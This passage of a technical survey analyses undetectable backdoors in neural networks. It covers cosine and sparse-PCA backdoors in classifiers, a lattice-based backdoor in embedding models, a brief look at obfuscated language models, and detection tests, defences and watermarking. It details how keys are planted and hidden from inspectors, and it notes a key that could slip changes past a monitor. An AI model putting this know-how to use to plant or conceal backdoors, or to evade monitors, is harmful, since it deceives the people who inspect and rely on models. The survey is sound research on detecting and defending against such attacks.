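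The cosine backdoor would probably be fragile under training. With 10,000 coordinates, a weight vector has a length of about 100. If training moves it by 1% of its length in a random direction, its product with a key of length 20 typically shifts by about 0.2. A 2.5% move typically shifts the product by 0.5, the distance from a half-integer to the nearest whole number. The shifts differ between hidden units, so the cosines would no longer flip together. Real training doesn't move weights in random directions, so it might do less damage or more. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could make the backdoor survive training, and Collins and colleagues did not test it.

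### An attacker without the key does better

The most damaging objection comes from Christ and Gunn, who observe that this backdoor's strength is below one. Bogdanov and colleagues' formula for strength applies to a different kind of adversarial example, in which distant inputs get nearly the same output. For a backdoor that flips answers, the natural equivalent compares the smallest changes that each side needs.

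A short calculation supports the objection. In the example with 10,000 coordinates, adding 1 to a single coordinate of the input changes ⟨g, x⟩ in each hidden unit by one of the random weights in g. This shifts the angle inside the cosine by a random amount, typically about a full turn, so the cosine's new value is almost unrelated to its old one. The new weighted sum is about as likely to be positive as negative, so the attacker has roughly a 50% chance of flipping the answer. If the answer stays the same, the attacker can try another coordinate, and the chance of failing ten times in a row is about 1 in 1,000.

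The attacker without the key changes one coordinate by 1, while the key holder changes 100 coordinates by a total length of 20, so the strength measured by length is at most about 1/20. Undetectability doesn't help the key holder, because if this simple attack worked on honest networks but not on backdoored ones, running it would be an efficient test for the backdoor, which the theorem rules out.

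The 2026 experiment fits this account. When Collins and colleagues added a random vector instead of the real key, 48.9% of answers changed. They treat this as the chance level, and the comparison does show that the real key differs from a random vector. But someone who tried random vectors would still change the answer about half the time.

A trigger of length 20 is not small for an RFF network, even though it is shorter than the √d, or 100, that Goldwasser and colleagues gave in 2022 for natural adversarial perturbations. That figure doesn't rule out errors at smaller distances, and RFF networks have errors at much smaller distances because their cosines change so quickly. By the similarity formula, two inputs half a unit apart already have almost zero similarity, and the trigger is 40 times that length.

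Rescaling the inputs doesn't solve the problem. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 2 would push them outside the allowed range. If they run from 0 to 255, a change of 2 is invisible, but two images that differ by one brightness level in a single pixel have a similarity of about 3 billionths, so the network can't learn anything useful about new images. Smaller random weights would let the network learn, but the key would have to be longer by the same factor.

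The key still has some practical value because its holder knows in advance that the change will work and can use it without seeing the classifier. Someone without the key needs a copy of the classifier or a few chances to query it, which a bank might refuse to give. This advantage is much smaller than the one Goldwasser and colleagues describe, in which outsiders can't find adversarial examples at all.

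A long key is less of a drawback in a variant that Vaikuntanathan and colleagues describe, in which the provider draws weight vectors whose products with the key are close to whole numbers instead of half-integers. Adding the key to an input then shifts every cosine by almost a whole number of periods, so two very different inputs produce nearly the same features and get the same answer.

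## Sparse secrets in the weights of image classifiers

Goldwasser and colleagues also designed a backdoor for networks of random ReLUs instead of random cosines. Its secrecy depends on how hard it is to notice that the random weights vary slightly more along one secret direction than along the others. In 2026, Choudhary and colleagues relied on the same difficulty to hide a backdoor in ordinary pretrained image classifiers. They believe it is the first attack on practical architectures with a proof that no efficient test can find it. But the proof compares the backdoored model with a noisy copy of the original, and the models they tested are far outside the range the proof covers.

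### A faint direction in random noise

Suppose an inspector receives t lists of d random numbers, and has to decide which of two normal distributions they came from:

N(0, I) or N(0, I + θvvᵀ).

In the first distribution, the variance is 1 in every direction. In the second, it is 1 + θ along a secret direction v and 1 in every direction at right angles to v. Only k of the d coordinates of v are non-zero. Telling the two distributions apart is called the sparse PCA detection problem. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard way to find the directions in which data varies most.

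Suppose there are 10,000 lists of 10,000 numbers, with v spread evenly over 100 coordinates and θ = 0.5. Someone who knew v could project the lists onto it and measure a variance of about 1.5, whereas pure noise would give 1, give or take 0.014. Someone who didn't know v could measure the variance of each coordinate separately, but the extra 0.5 is spread over 100 coordinates, so each has a variance of only 1.005. The highest measured variance among 10,000 coordinates of pure noise would be about 1.06, so these 100 wouldn't stand out. Ordinary PCA fails too, because with this much data it only detects a spike if θ is above about 1. Trying every set of 100 coordinates would work, but there are far too many to try.

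The coordinate-by-coordinate test starts to succeed when θ/k is larger than about 2√(log d/t). This helps explain the range that Choudhary and colleagues assume to be hard:

k = d^α with 0 < α ≤ ½, and θ = o(k√(log d/t)).

The o(…) means that θ shrinks to nothing relative to the expression in brackets as d grows. (At α = ½ the range is slightly too generous. Ordinary PCA catches spikes clearly above √(d/t), which is below the stated limit by a factor of √(log d).)

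### Planted cliques and a slowly shrinking advantage

The evidence that sparse PCA is hard comes from a problem about graphs. Imagine 10,000 people, where a coin toss decides whether each pair are friends. Someone may then have planted a clique by picking 50 people and making them all friends with one another. The inspector has to say whether this happened. An exhaustive search would settle the question, because chance almost never produces even 30 mutual friends in a group this size. Counting each person's friends doesn't reliably reveal the clique, because membership adds only about 25 friends to the usual 5,000, and the usual count already varies by about 50 from person to person. Researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can detect a planted clique much smaller than the square root of the number of people, here 100.

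Theorists, starting with Berthet and Rigollet in 2013, showed how to turn such a graph into sparse PCA samples, so an efficient detector for the hidden direction would also detect the clique.

This evidence supports a weaker guarantee than the one for signatures, because even counting friendships gives a small distinguishing advantage in the clique problem. The 10,000 people have about 25 million friendships, with a standard deviation of about 3,500, and the clique adds about 600. A test that flags high counts has an advantage of about 7%. For n people and a clique of size k, the advantage is roughly 0.28k²/n. It tends to zero if k grows more slowly than √n, but it never falls much below 1/n, so it isn't negligible.

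Choudhary and colleagues therefore claim only that the advantage of any efficient test is o(1), meaning it tends to zero as the layers get wider. They can't say how fast it does so, because the planted clique conjecture doesn't specify a rate. For a layer of a given width, the bound could be 0.001 or 0.3. A small advantage also adds up if one provider supplies many models. In the friendship example, the total count over 1,000 graphs with planted cliques would be more than five standard deviations too high.

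### The random ReLU network

In the 2022 construction, each hidden unit computes ReLU(⟨g, x⟩) with a random weight vector g. The network outputs 1 if the average over all the units exceeds a threshold, and −1 otherwise. Training sets only the threshold. An honest provider draws each g from N(0, I), while a malicious one draws it from N(0, I + θvvᵀ) and keeps v as the backdoor key. The trigger adds λv to the input, which makes the products ⟨g, x⟩ vary more. Because ReLU sets negative products to zero, the average rises and the output changes from −1 to 1. The backdoor can't change an output of 1 to −1.

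For an input of length 1, the average is about 0.40. With θ = 1 and λ = 2, the trigger raises it to about 1.20. Without the key, adding 2 to any single coordinate raises it to about 0.89, and adding 2.83 matches the trigger exactly. The key therefore gives an attacker little advantage here, as with the cosine backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to optimise the construction, and the honest network is also a poor classifier. Its average depends almost entirely on the length of the input, so it gives nearly the same score to all inputs of length 1.

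Their parameters also need correcting. They allow α < ½ with a constant θ and about as many hidden units as input coordinates, which is outside the hard range. With a million hidden units, a million input coordinates, a key of 100 coordinates and θ = 1, the variance of each key coordinate would be 1.01. That is about seven standard errors above 1, while the largest chance deviation among a million coordinates is about five, so the key would be detectable. A smaller θ would hide the key but make it even less useful.

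### A sparse signal in a pretrained classifier

Choudhary and colleagues start with a trained classifier. Its encoder turns an image into a representation, and one or more fully connected layers turn the representation into a score for each class. The attack leaves the encoder unchanged and optimises a trigger, a faint pattern that changes each pixel value by at most 24 out of 255, so that adding it to any image moves the image's representation along a secret direction s.

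The attack then alters some of the weight vectors in the fully connected layers:

w̃ⱼ = wⱼ + ηⱼ + ξⱼs.

Here ηⱼ is random noise with variance τ² in every direction, and ξⱼ is a random number with variance σ² that sets the signal's strength. In the last layer, the attacker gives the largest ξ to the target class. Suppose the trigger adds 5s to the representation and three classes have ξ values of 3, −1 and 0.5. Their scores change by about 15, −5 and 2.5, so the first class probably gets the highest score. An ordinary image has only a small component along s, so the signal should barely affect its scores.

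The table shows percentages averaged over ten runs. CIFAR-10 contains photographs of ten kinds of object, SVHN of house numbers, and GTSRB of German traffic signs. "Noise only" is a copy of the original model with the noise ηⱼ but no signal.

| Data | Network | Accuracy, original → backdoored | Trigger success, noise only | Trigger success, backdoored | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
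| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2 → 74.1 | 0.3 | 99.5 | over 99 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 → 78.3 | 1.8 | 93.5 | 40.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-Small | 97.5 → 97.3 | 18.8 | 99.6 | over 99 |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1 → 85.2 | 29.0 | 75.5 | 71.1 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3 → 85.2 | 0.9 | 80.4 | 3.1 |
| SVHN | ViT-Small | 96.9 → 95.5 | 0.4 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7 → 80.8 | 12.4 | 75.0 | 4.9 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4 → 87.4 | 2.8 | 60.8 | 21.9 |
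| GTSRB | ViT-Small | 98.0 → 97.6 | 1.2 | 70.8 | 56.2 |

The attack was unreliable on traffic signs, with a standard deviation between runs of 24 to 29 points. Fine-tuning consisted of 20 passes over a few hundred clean images and changed only the fully connected layers. It nearly eliminated the backdoor in two cases but did almost nothing in three others, so a client can't rely on it.

Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN had a mean distinguishing advantage of 0.12, but this is an average of absolute differences between two rates, so even random verdicts would score above zero. Neural Cleanse flagged 30 of the 90 backdoored models and 31 of the 90 noise-only ones. FeatureRE gave every model the same verdict in eight of the nine settings. UNICORN flagged 28 backdoored models and 15 noise-only ones, so it may have a real but weak ability to tell them apart.

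### The proof and the missing accuracy

The proof is a short reduction from sparse PCA. Adding τyⱼ to the original weight vectors wⱼ, where the yⱼ are sparse PCA samples, gives exactly the noise-only model if the samples are pure noise, and exactly the backdoored model, with θ = σ²/τ², if they contain a hidden direction. A test that told the two models apart would therefore solve sparse PCA.

The original weights are fixed, so knowing them doesn't help the inspector. Networks with several altered layers need an extra argument, because the secret direction in each layer depends on the random numbers in the previous layer. Only the ConvNet needs this argument, since the attack changes just one layer in the other two networks.

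The accuracy figures don't fit this result, because an undetectable backdoor can't lower accuracy noticeably. The noise-only models were within 0.24 points of the original's accuracy in every setting, but the backdoored models lost between 0.2 and 9.1 points, a wider range than the 1.5 to 8.5 that Choudhary and colleagues give in their summary. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 averaged 86.8% with noise only and 78.3% with the backdoor, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 4.3. If the results are roughly normally distributed, flagging every model below 85% would catch about 94% of the backdoored models and fewer than 1% of the others. This test is much simpler than the three detectors, and its advantage is more than 0.9.

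This is consistent with the theorem, because the tested signals were much too strong for it to apply. ResNet-18 represents each image with 512 numbers, and on CIFAR-10 the attack alters ten weight vectors and uses k = 22, so θ must be well below about 17 to fall in the hard range. The values Choudhary and colleagues report for ResNet-18 correspond to a θ of roughly 9,200 to 25,600. An inspector who subtracted the original weights, as the proof allows, could find the secret direction with ordinary PCA.

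They defend these settings on the grounds that θ/k doesn't grow systematically with layer width, which they call compatible with the asymptotic requirement. It is compatible only for extremely wide layers. With ten altered weight vectors, √(log d/10) stays below 419, the smallest ResNet-18 ratio, until d has more than 760,000 digits.

An attacker would have to make the signal at least 23 times weaker relative to the noise to bring ResNet-18 back into the hard range. Stronger noise would start to change the model's answers, and a weaker signal would need a trigger that pushed the representation much further. Choudhary and colleagues don't demonstrate a setting that satisfies both requirements.

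In their experiments, Choudhary and colleagues also chose the secret direction by optimisation, to get a stronger response from the encoder. Sparse PCA is hard when the direction is random, but here the defender has the same encoder and could run the same optimisation, then check the weights along the directions it finds. They reply that different random starting points lead to different directions. That may be true, but the planted clique conjecture doesn't support it, because it is a claim about the optimisation.

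### Is a noised copy an honest model?

Even if the signal were weak, the proof would have another problem. Goldwasser and colleagues compare a backdoored model with what the agreed training procedure would produce. Nobody can write down the distribution of weights that ordinary training produces, so Choudhary and colleagues use the noise-only model as their reference instead. They argue that whether a model has a backdoor depends only on how it classifies inputs. If the noise doesn't change the classifications, any sound detector has to pass the noise-only model, and it also has to pass the backdoored model if it can't tell the two apart. In their tests, the noise-only model classified 97.2% to nearly 100% of images the same way as the original.

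Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that this reference is no longer a naturally occurring distribution of weights. This matters in practice when an attacker adds the backdoor to a well-known public model, because a platform can compare the file with the original and reject it if the weights have changed. The comparison wouldn't count as a successful test under Choudhary and colleagues' definition, since it would also reject a harmless noised copy. But hardly anyone uploads such copies, so the platform would lose little by rejecting them.

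For weak enough signals, the theorem rules out an efficient way to tell whether added noise conceals a backdoor, but it doesn't rule out detecting the noise itself. If a bank and Snoogle had agreed that training should end with the addition of random noise, the noised models would be the honest distribution and the objection would no longer apply.

Eggen and colleagues also object that the proof assumes ReLUs, while many modern networks use other activation functions. This objection seems less serious. The signal needs ReLUs to pass from one fully connected layer to the next, but the reduction to sparse PCA concerns only how the attacker draws the weights.

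### Amplifying what the network has learned

A network that can tell deer from horses must represent the two differently, so some direction in its representation leads from one class to the other. Eggen and colleagues, who add no noise, find this direction by fitting a simple linear classifier to the representations of the two classes. They keep only the direction's largest entries as the key v.

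Before training, the provider adds a linear layer just before the output layer. After training, it multiplies the added layer's weights by a matrix chosen to raise their variance along v from σ² to about σ² + θ. It then merges this layer into the output layer, so that the finished network has the standard architecture. Finally, it optimises a pattern that pushes images of the source class along v. The backdoor affects only images of that class and makes the network assign them to one target class.

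The researchers tested 16 pairs of classes, using CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images. The table gives the results for six pairs, in percent. The pruning, clipping and noise columns show how often the trigger still worked after a defender removed weights, capped the largest ones or added random noise. The defender stopped before clean accuracy fell by more than about 5%.

| Network and classes | Accuracy, clean → backdoored | Trigger on clean model | Trigger on backdoored model | Pruning | Clipping | Noise |
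|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, basophil → eosinophil | 98 → 98 | 19 | 96 | 100 | 73 | 89 |
| ResNet-18, erythroblast → basophil | 98 → 97 | 49 | 90 | 66 | 54 | 55 |
| ResNet-18, ship → truck | 94 → 91 | 33 | 93 | 93 | 92 | 85 |
| ResNet-18, lymphocytes → debris | 93 → 87 | 27 | 88 | 99 | 35 | 68 |
| ViT, lymphocyte → monocyte | 99 → 99 | 25 | 98 | 44 | 78 | 71 |
| ViT, car → truck | 95 → 94 | 91 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 93 |

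Across all 16 pairs, the trigger worked on 85% to 100% of source images in the backdoored models. It also worked on clean models, with an average success rate of 53%, compared with 93% for backdoored models. For cars and trucks, the trigger was already an effective adversarial pattern without the backdoor, which added only four percentage points.

Eggen and colleagues conclude that no defence neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable, but their clean-model figures suggest otherwise for some pairs. Clipping reduced the trigger's success on erythroblasts from 90% to 54%, close to the 49% it achieved with no backdoor, and the model still classified 96% of clean images correctly. Adding noise worked about as well. Clipping also removed most of the backdoor's effect on lymphocytes and debris. None of the three methods had much effect on other pairs, and pruning sometimes made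 the trigger more effective.

Five epochs of fine-tuning did not reliably remove the backdoor either, although the researchers accept that enough fine-tuning would, since it eventually amounts to retraining. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor for all 16 pairs, which is unsurprising because this trigger has to work on only one class of images. SmoothInv, which is designed to reconstruct a trigger from a single image, found effective patterns for other classes as well as the real target, so it couldn't reliably identify the target.

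Clean accuracy fell by as much as nine points with ResNet-18 and three with ViT, but this loss may be avoidable. For basophils and eosinophils, the trigger worked 88% of the time at θ = 0.025, with no measurable loss of accuracy. At θ = 1 it always worked, but accuracy fell to 81%.

Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof of undetectability. The sparse PCA argument doesn't apply, because the key isn't random. They assume that the inspector knows θ and can estimate v by fitting the same linear classifier. But in their account, the inspector has no way to know how much variance along v would be normal, since honest training also strengthens the directions that separate classes. They conjecture that for some settings no practical test can distinguish a planted spike from a learned one.

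That conjecture also rests on the assumption that the inspector can't train any clean models for comparison. This may be true of a bank with no data or computing power of its own. But cryptographic undetectability has to hold even if the inspector runs the agreed training procedure. An inspector able to train a few dozen clean networks could measure the variance along the direction between each pair of classes and see whether the delivered model stands out. Eggen and colleagues did not test their backdoor against such an inspector.

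## A backdoor hidden even from unlimited computation

The random-cosine and sparse-PCA backdoors both leave a pattern in the weights that an inspector with unlimited time could find. In an ICML 2026 machine learning paper, Bogdanov and colleagues describe a backdoor that even an exhaustive search would not expose. The planter's advantage is knowing one key. The search would find that key, but it would also find a vast number of equally good keys that exist by chance, and an honestly trained network has almost exactly as many.

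### Three conditions on the network

The proof covers only networks that meet three conditions. First, the network must start with a random layer that training never changes. This layer compresses an input of n numbers into m numbers, with m smaller than n, by multiplying it by a matrix A. Each entry of A comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Such layers also have a legitimate use, which is to shrink data with little computation. This works because random projections roughly preserve the distances between points, as William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss showed in 1984, so long as nobody chooses the points after seeing the matrix.

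Second, the rest of the network, g, must neither shrink nor stretch distances much. For some positive α and β, it has to satisfy

α‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖g(u) − g(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖

for all u and v. This rules out ordinary ReLUs but allows "leaky" ones, which multiply negative numbers by a small slope such as 0.01 instead of setting them to zero. It also rules out any later layer with fewer outputs than inputs, and so most classifiers, which end by squeezing everything into one score per class. The networks that qualify are mainly embedding models, which turn an input into a list of numbers for other software to compare.

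Third, the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255. Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss*, explain why both restrictions matter. Suppose A has a single row, (√2, 1). If inputs didn't have to be whole numbers, anyone could add (1, −√2) to an input without changing the result. If they had to be whole numbers but could be of any size, adding (408, −577) would change the result by less than 0.001. If the added vector's entries could only be −1, 0 or 1, the smallest change would come from adding (1, −1), which changes the result by 0.41.

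### Drawing the key before the weights

The backdoor key z is a list of n entries, each 1 or −1, for which Az is almost zero. To activate the backdoor, the key holder adds z to an input x. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az, the first layer gives nearly the same result for x + z as for x, and the later layers can't magnify the difference much.

For a single row of weights, finding z means splitting the weights into two groups with almost equal sums. A row of 100 weights allows 2¹⁰⁰ splits, so some should balance to more than 25 decimal places. Nobody knows an efficient way to find splits nearly that good in long rows. Adding rows to the matrix makes the task harder still, because one z has to balance every row at once.

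The planter avoids the search by choosing z first and then drawing weights to fit it:

1. Toss a coin for each entry of z.
2. For each row, draw a tiny target b from a normal distribution with variance n, cut off beyond ±κ√n. The number κ sets how closely the row must balance.
3. Draw an ordinary random row r and correct it along z, so that the final row is a = r + ((b − ⟨r, z⟩)/n) z.

If n = 4, z = (1, −1, −1, 1), b = 0 and r = (0.9, −0.3, 1.2, 0.4), the dot product of r and z is 0.4, so the planter subtracts 0.1 times z from r and gets a = (0.8, −0.2, 1.3, 0.3). The input (3, 1, 4, 1) then gives 7.7. Adding the key z changes the input to (4, 0, 3, 2), which also gives 7.7.

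As with the cosine backdoor, the planter tampers only with the first layer's random numbers and runs the rest of the training honestly.

### Why the weights are not quite Gaussian

Each backdoored row is a normal random row that happens to balance along z, and z itself is random. Even so, A doesn't have exactly the honest distribution, because some matrices have more solutions (keys that would work for them) than others, and the planter is more likely to end up with one that has many.

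Suppose honest training picks one of two matrices with equal probability, and one matrix has a single solution while the other has three. A planter who picks one of the four solutions at random and uses its matrix gets the second matrix with probability 0.75 instead of 0.5, so the total variation distance from honest training is 0.25. If the matrices had 99 and 101 solutions, the distance would be 0.005.

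In general, if N(A) is the number of solutions, the backdoored density is proportional to the honest density times N(A). Everything therefore depends on how much N(A) varies between honest matrices. Bogdanov and colleagues measure this with the Rényi divergence,

D₂ = ln(E[N²] / E[N]²),

where E is the average over honest matrices, and then use a standard inequality, d_TV ≤ √(D₂/2). For the matrices with one and three solutions, E[N²] is 5 and E[N]² is 4, so the bound is about 0.33, compared with a true distance of 0.25.

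N² counts pairs of solutions. If any two keys worked or failed independently, E[N²] would equal E[N]² and the distance would be zero. But two keys with correlation ρ (1 if they are identical, 0 if they agree in exactly half their entries) depend on partly the same sums, which raises the chance that both work by a factor of up to (1 − ρ²)^(−m/2). For a typical pair, ρ is only about 1/√n, so with n = 5,120 and m = 256 the factor is about 1.025. The factor is much larger for keys that closely resemble each other, but such pairs are rare.

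There also have to be many solutions to begin with, or planting one would stand out. The planter ensures this by making κ a constant multiple of 2^(−n/m) and no smaller. With m = 256 and κ = 2 × 2^(−n/m), an honest matrix has about 10⁵² solutions on average. The final bound on the total variation distance is

O(√((m/n) log(n/m) + e^(−Ω(m)))),

which tends to zero as m grows, provided n grows faster. (The published theorem has log(m/n), which would be negative, but its proof uses log(n/m).)

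### A simple test that beats guessing

"Statistically undetectable" allows a distance that is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense. Bogdanov and colleagues give an efficient test with an advantage of order √(m/n), and no test, however long it runs, can beat that by more than a logarithmic factor. The test adds up the squares of all the weights in the first layer. These squares total n on average in an honest row of n weights, but n − 1 in a backdoored row, because it has almost no component in the direction of z.

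For the matrix with n = 5,120 and m = 256, the honest total averages 1,310,720 with a standard deviation of about 1,600, and the backdoor lowers it by 256. An inspector who flags totals below the midpoint between the honest and backdoored averages has an advantage of about 0.06. This is little use against a single model, but across 400 backdoored models with different keys, the average total would be about three standard errors too low.

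The guarantee is weaker in this respect than the one for the cosine backdoor, where every efficient test should have only a negligible advantage. But more computing power hardly helps an inspector against this backdoor.

### How strong the backdoor is

For a network M, Bogdanov and colleagues calculate backdoor strength as

(smallest ‖M(x′) − M(x)‖ that an efficient attacker can reach) / (largest ‖M(x + z) − M(x)‖ over all inputs x).

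The key must work on every input, while the attacker may pick any two different inputs x and x′.

Hard lattice problems limit the attacker. The later layers can't bring together two inputs that the first layer keeps well apart, so the attacker has to find a difference x′ − x that A almost cancels. In 2025, Bogdanov and colleagues compared how nearly A can cancel a difference with how near algorithms can get. For differences with entries of −1, 0 and 1 and a compression ratio n/m of 20, A should shrink some to about 3 ten-billionths of their usual length. Known efficient algorithms find differences that shrink to about 0.2 of their usual length, ignoring constants. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that getting below roughly 1/√n would solve the kind of lattice problem that also protects the cosine backdoor. The evidence is weaker between 1/√n and what known algorithms achieve, and it rules out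 only some kinds of algorithm there.

Those results concern honest matrices, but a small Rényi divergence D₂ extends them to backdoored ones. An attacker who succeeds with probability p against backdoored networks must succeed with probability at least p²/e^(D₂) against honest ones. If p is 1% and D₂ is small, that is about 1 in 10,000, still far more than the lattice assumption allows. A small total variation distance wouldn't be enough, because even at a distance of 0.05, an attacker could succeed against 5% of backdoored networks and never against honest ones.

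Theorem 7 combines the two sides. It applies to networks with d layers and leaky ReLUs of slope s, in which no later layer stretches one direction more than γ times as much as another. If m grows as some power of n but more slowly than n, the strength is at least of order

s^d · 2^(n/m) / (√n · m^(1/2+ε) · γ^(d−1))

for any ε > 0. The table works this out for m = 256 and γ = 1, ignoring constants and the small factor m^ε.

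| | n/m = 20 | n/m = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Input coordinates, n | 5,120 | 25,600 |
| 2^(n/m) | about 10⁶ | about 10³⁰ |
| Strength if later layers preserve distances | about 900 | about 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Strength with three leaky layers, s = 0.01 | about 0.001 | about 5 × 10²⁰ |
| √(m/n) | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Advantage of the sum-of-squares test | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Making the compression five times as severe multiplies the backdoor's strength by more than 10²³ but only about halves the test's advantage. A powerful backdoor therefore requires much less compression than a well-hidden one.

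The later layers can greatly reduce this strength, at least in the proof's worst case, where each leaky layer with the usual slope of 0.01 divides it by 100. With n/m = 20 and three layers, the theorem no longer guarantees that the key has any useful effect. With n/m = 100 the guarantee still holds in theory, but it assumes weights with about 30 correct digits, and ordinary 32-bit weights have about seven. Rounding to 32 bits would typically leave each entry of Az at a few millionths instead of around 10⁻²⁸, and the strength would then be closer to 10,000 than to 10²⁶.

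### Similar outputs, not chosen answers

This backdoor makes a model give the same answer to an input x and to x + z, whereas the backdoors in earlier sections make a model give a wrong answer. If the bank's model rejects an application x, it will almost certainly reject x + z as well, so Snoogle couldn't use this key to sell approvals.

Bogdanov and colleagues call the pairs invariance-based adversarial examples, a term with a stricter meaning in earlier work. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) argued that networks can be too insensitive to changes in their input as well as too sensitive, and they changed the content of almost any image without changing the network's hidden activations. For such an example, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*,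 required that the change be small, that the model's answer stay the same, and that people label the new input differently. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a handwritten 3 into a 5, but robust models still classified it as a 3.

The 2026 definition drops the human label, so any two different inputs count if their outputs are close enough. In the basic construction, the inputs differ by exactly 1 in every coordinate, which puts them √n apart, or 28 for an image of 784 pixels. On a scale from 0 to 255, nobody would notice the change, and a good model should give nearly the same output for both inputs. The backdoored model is unusual only in how close its two outputs are.

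The key holder can make the change visible by adding 50z instead of z. The inputs are then 1,400 apart, and the difference in output, though 50 times larger, is still tiny. But the second input is always the first plus the same pattern of random static, so the key holder can't make a picture of one person match a picture of another.

Data made of yes-or-no fields restricts the key holder even more. If every coordinate must be 0 or 1, the key holder can add z to exactly one input and get an allowed result. That input has a 0 wherever z has a 1 and a 1 wherever z has a −1.

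Unrelated inputs with similar outputs can do harm. Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020), in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, generated unrelated text that language models of the time judged equivalent to a given passage. A model for spotting duplicate questions accepted it as a paraphrase with 97% confidence on average, and inserting such text into irrelevant documents moved their median search rank from 1,000 to around 10. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes a similar danger for the perceptual hashes that platforms use to recognise known images: two visibly different files can collide and cause a false match. In both cases the attacker has some control over the second input's content, which z doesn't provide.

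A more natural target would be a system that detects change, such as a monitor that compares embeddings of thousands of sensor readings from one hour to the next. Someone with the key could shift all the readings at once without setting off an alarm. Nobody has demonstrated such an attack.

### Ankle boots and random matrices

Bogdanov and colleagues built a small embedding model for Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing. Its frozen first layer compresses 784 pixels to 256 numbers, and an extra term in the loss keeps the later layers from distorting distances. A simple classifier using the embeddings is about 89% accurate, while purely linear models reach at most 84%. The researchers then added a scaled-up key to a picture of an ankle boot. The altered picture's embedding was much closer to the original's than another ankle boot's embedding was. To leave room for the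 key's changes, they had to make all the pictures greyer, which lowered accuracy to about 86.5%.

The theorem guarantees almost nothing for this network. The network's compression ratio is only about 3, so even with perfect later layers the formula gives a strength of about 0.02. The sum-of-squares test would have an advantage of about 0.16. Bogdanov and colleagues report that some settings bring the colliding embeddings orders of magnitude closer together than the embeddings of other pictures in the same class, but they leave the total variation distance for future work.

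They also tested how well an attacker without the key could do against a single random layer with n = 100. Each method searched for a vector z with entries of −1, 0 or 1 that made Az as short as possible. The table gives the length of Az that each method reached.

| m | Planted key | Shortest single column | Column-by-column balancing | Rounding an exact solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
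| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The balancing and rounding methods both come from the 2025 paper. Balancing goes through the columns of A one at a time and picks each entry to keep the running total short. Rounding uses linear algebra to find a vector that A sends exactly to zero, then keeps only the signs of its entries. Even the best of 100 balancing runs was 200 to 400 million times worse than the key.

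These matrices, however, are statistically detectable. For m = 10, the chance that an honest matrix has any list of 1s and −1s as good as the planted key is less than 1 in 10⁷⁰, so an inspector with unlimited time could try every list and be practically certain whether the matrix has a backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical guarantee fails when κ is very small. They suggest that the backdoor may still be hidden from efficient tests, which would make it computationally undetectable like its predecessors, but they haven't proved this.

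If κ is too small, the key can also be found with the LLL algorithm, a standard, efficient method for finding short vectors in lattices, because the key then stands out enough from every other candidate. In tests with n up to 50 and a compression ratio of 10/3, LLL failed whenever κ was at least 10^(−m/3). For larger matrices, the researchers expect rounding errors to make LLL fail for any κ, but an attacker could reduce those errors by calculating with more digits.

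### Proving who trained a model

An honest company could use the same key to prove that it trained a model. The company plants z and keeps it secret. In a dispute it reveals z, and anyone can check that the model gives almost the same output on z as on an input of all zeros. If the lattice assumption holds, nobody else can produce a vector that passes this check, even with access to all the weights.

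Once the company reveals z, anyone who sees it can make the same claim, so z can't serve as proof again. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which would let the company show that it knows z without revealing it. These proofs are slow for most purposes, but they might be practical here because the check takes only two runs of the model.

*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018) had already proposed using backdoors as ownership marks, and pointed out that a thief might fine-tune the mark away or fraudulently claim ownership. According to *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (2025), most later schemes are claimed to resist removal but have little theoretical guarantee. Unlike the signature verifier that Ngo and colleagues use as a watermark, the new mark is spread across the whole first layer, so a thief has no separate part to cut out.

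Its proof rules out forgery only for the exact model the company released. A thief who can edit the weights could pick a new random key z′ and subtract from every row its component along z′. With 25,600 inputs, this changes each row by about 0.6% of its length, too little to affect the model much. The edited model would pass the check with z′. The company's key would almost certainly fail, because the edit typically moves each entry of Az from nearly zero to around 1. The thief would then hold a valid proof for the stolen copy, and the company would need other evidence, such as a dated record of its original weights, to show whose model came first.

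## Obfuscated networks and backdoors in language models

A signature backdoor works in any classifier, but anyone who reads the weights can find the signature verifier. White-box undetectable backdoors avoid this by hiding in random numbers, so their proofs cover only networks with random layers or added noise. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) keeps the verifier and obfuscates the whole network to hide it. The paper's theorem covers any training method and extends to language models, but only if honest providers obfuscate their models too.

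### What an obfuscator promises

The logic circuits "a OR (a AND b)" and "a AND (a OR b)" both have two gates and always output a. An indistinguishability obfuscator uses random numbers to rewrite a circuit as another one that gives the same outputs. If two circuits have the same size and give the same output for every input, no efficient test can determine which one was obfuscated.

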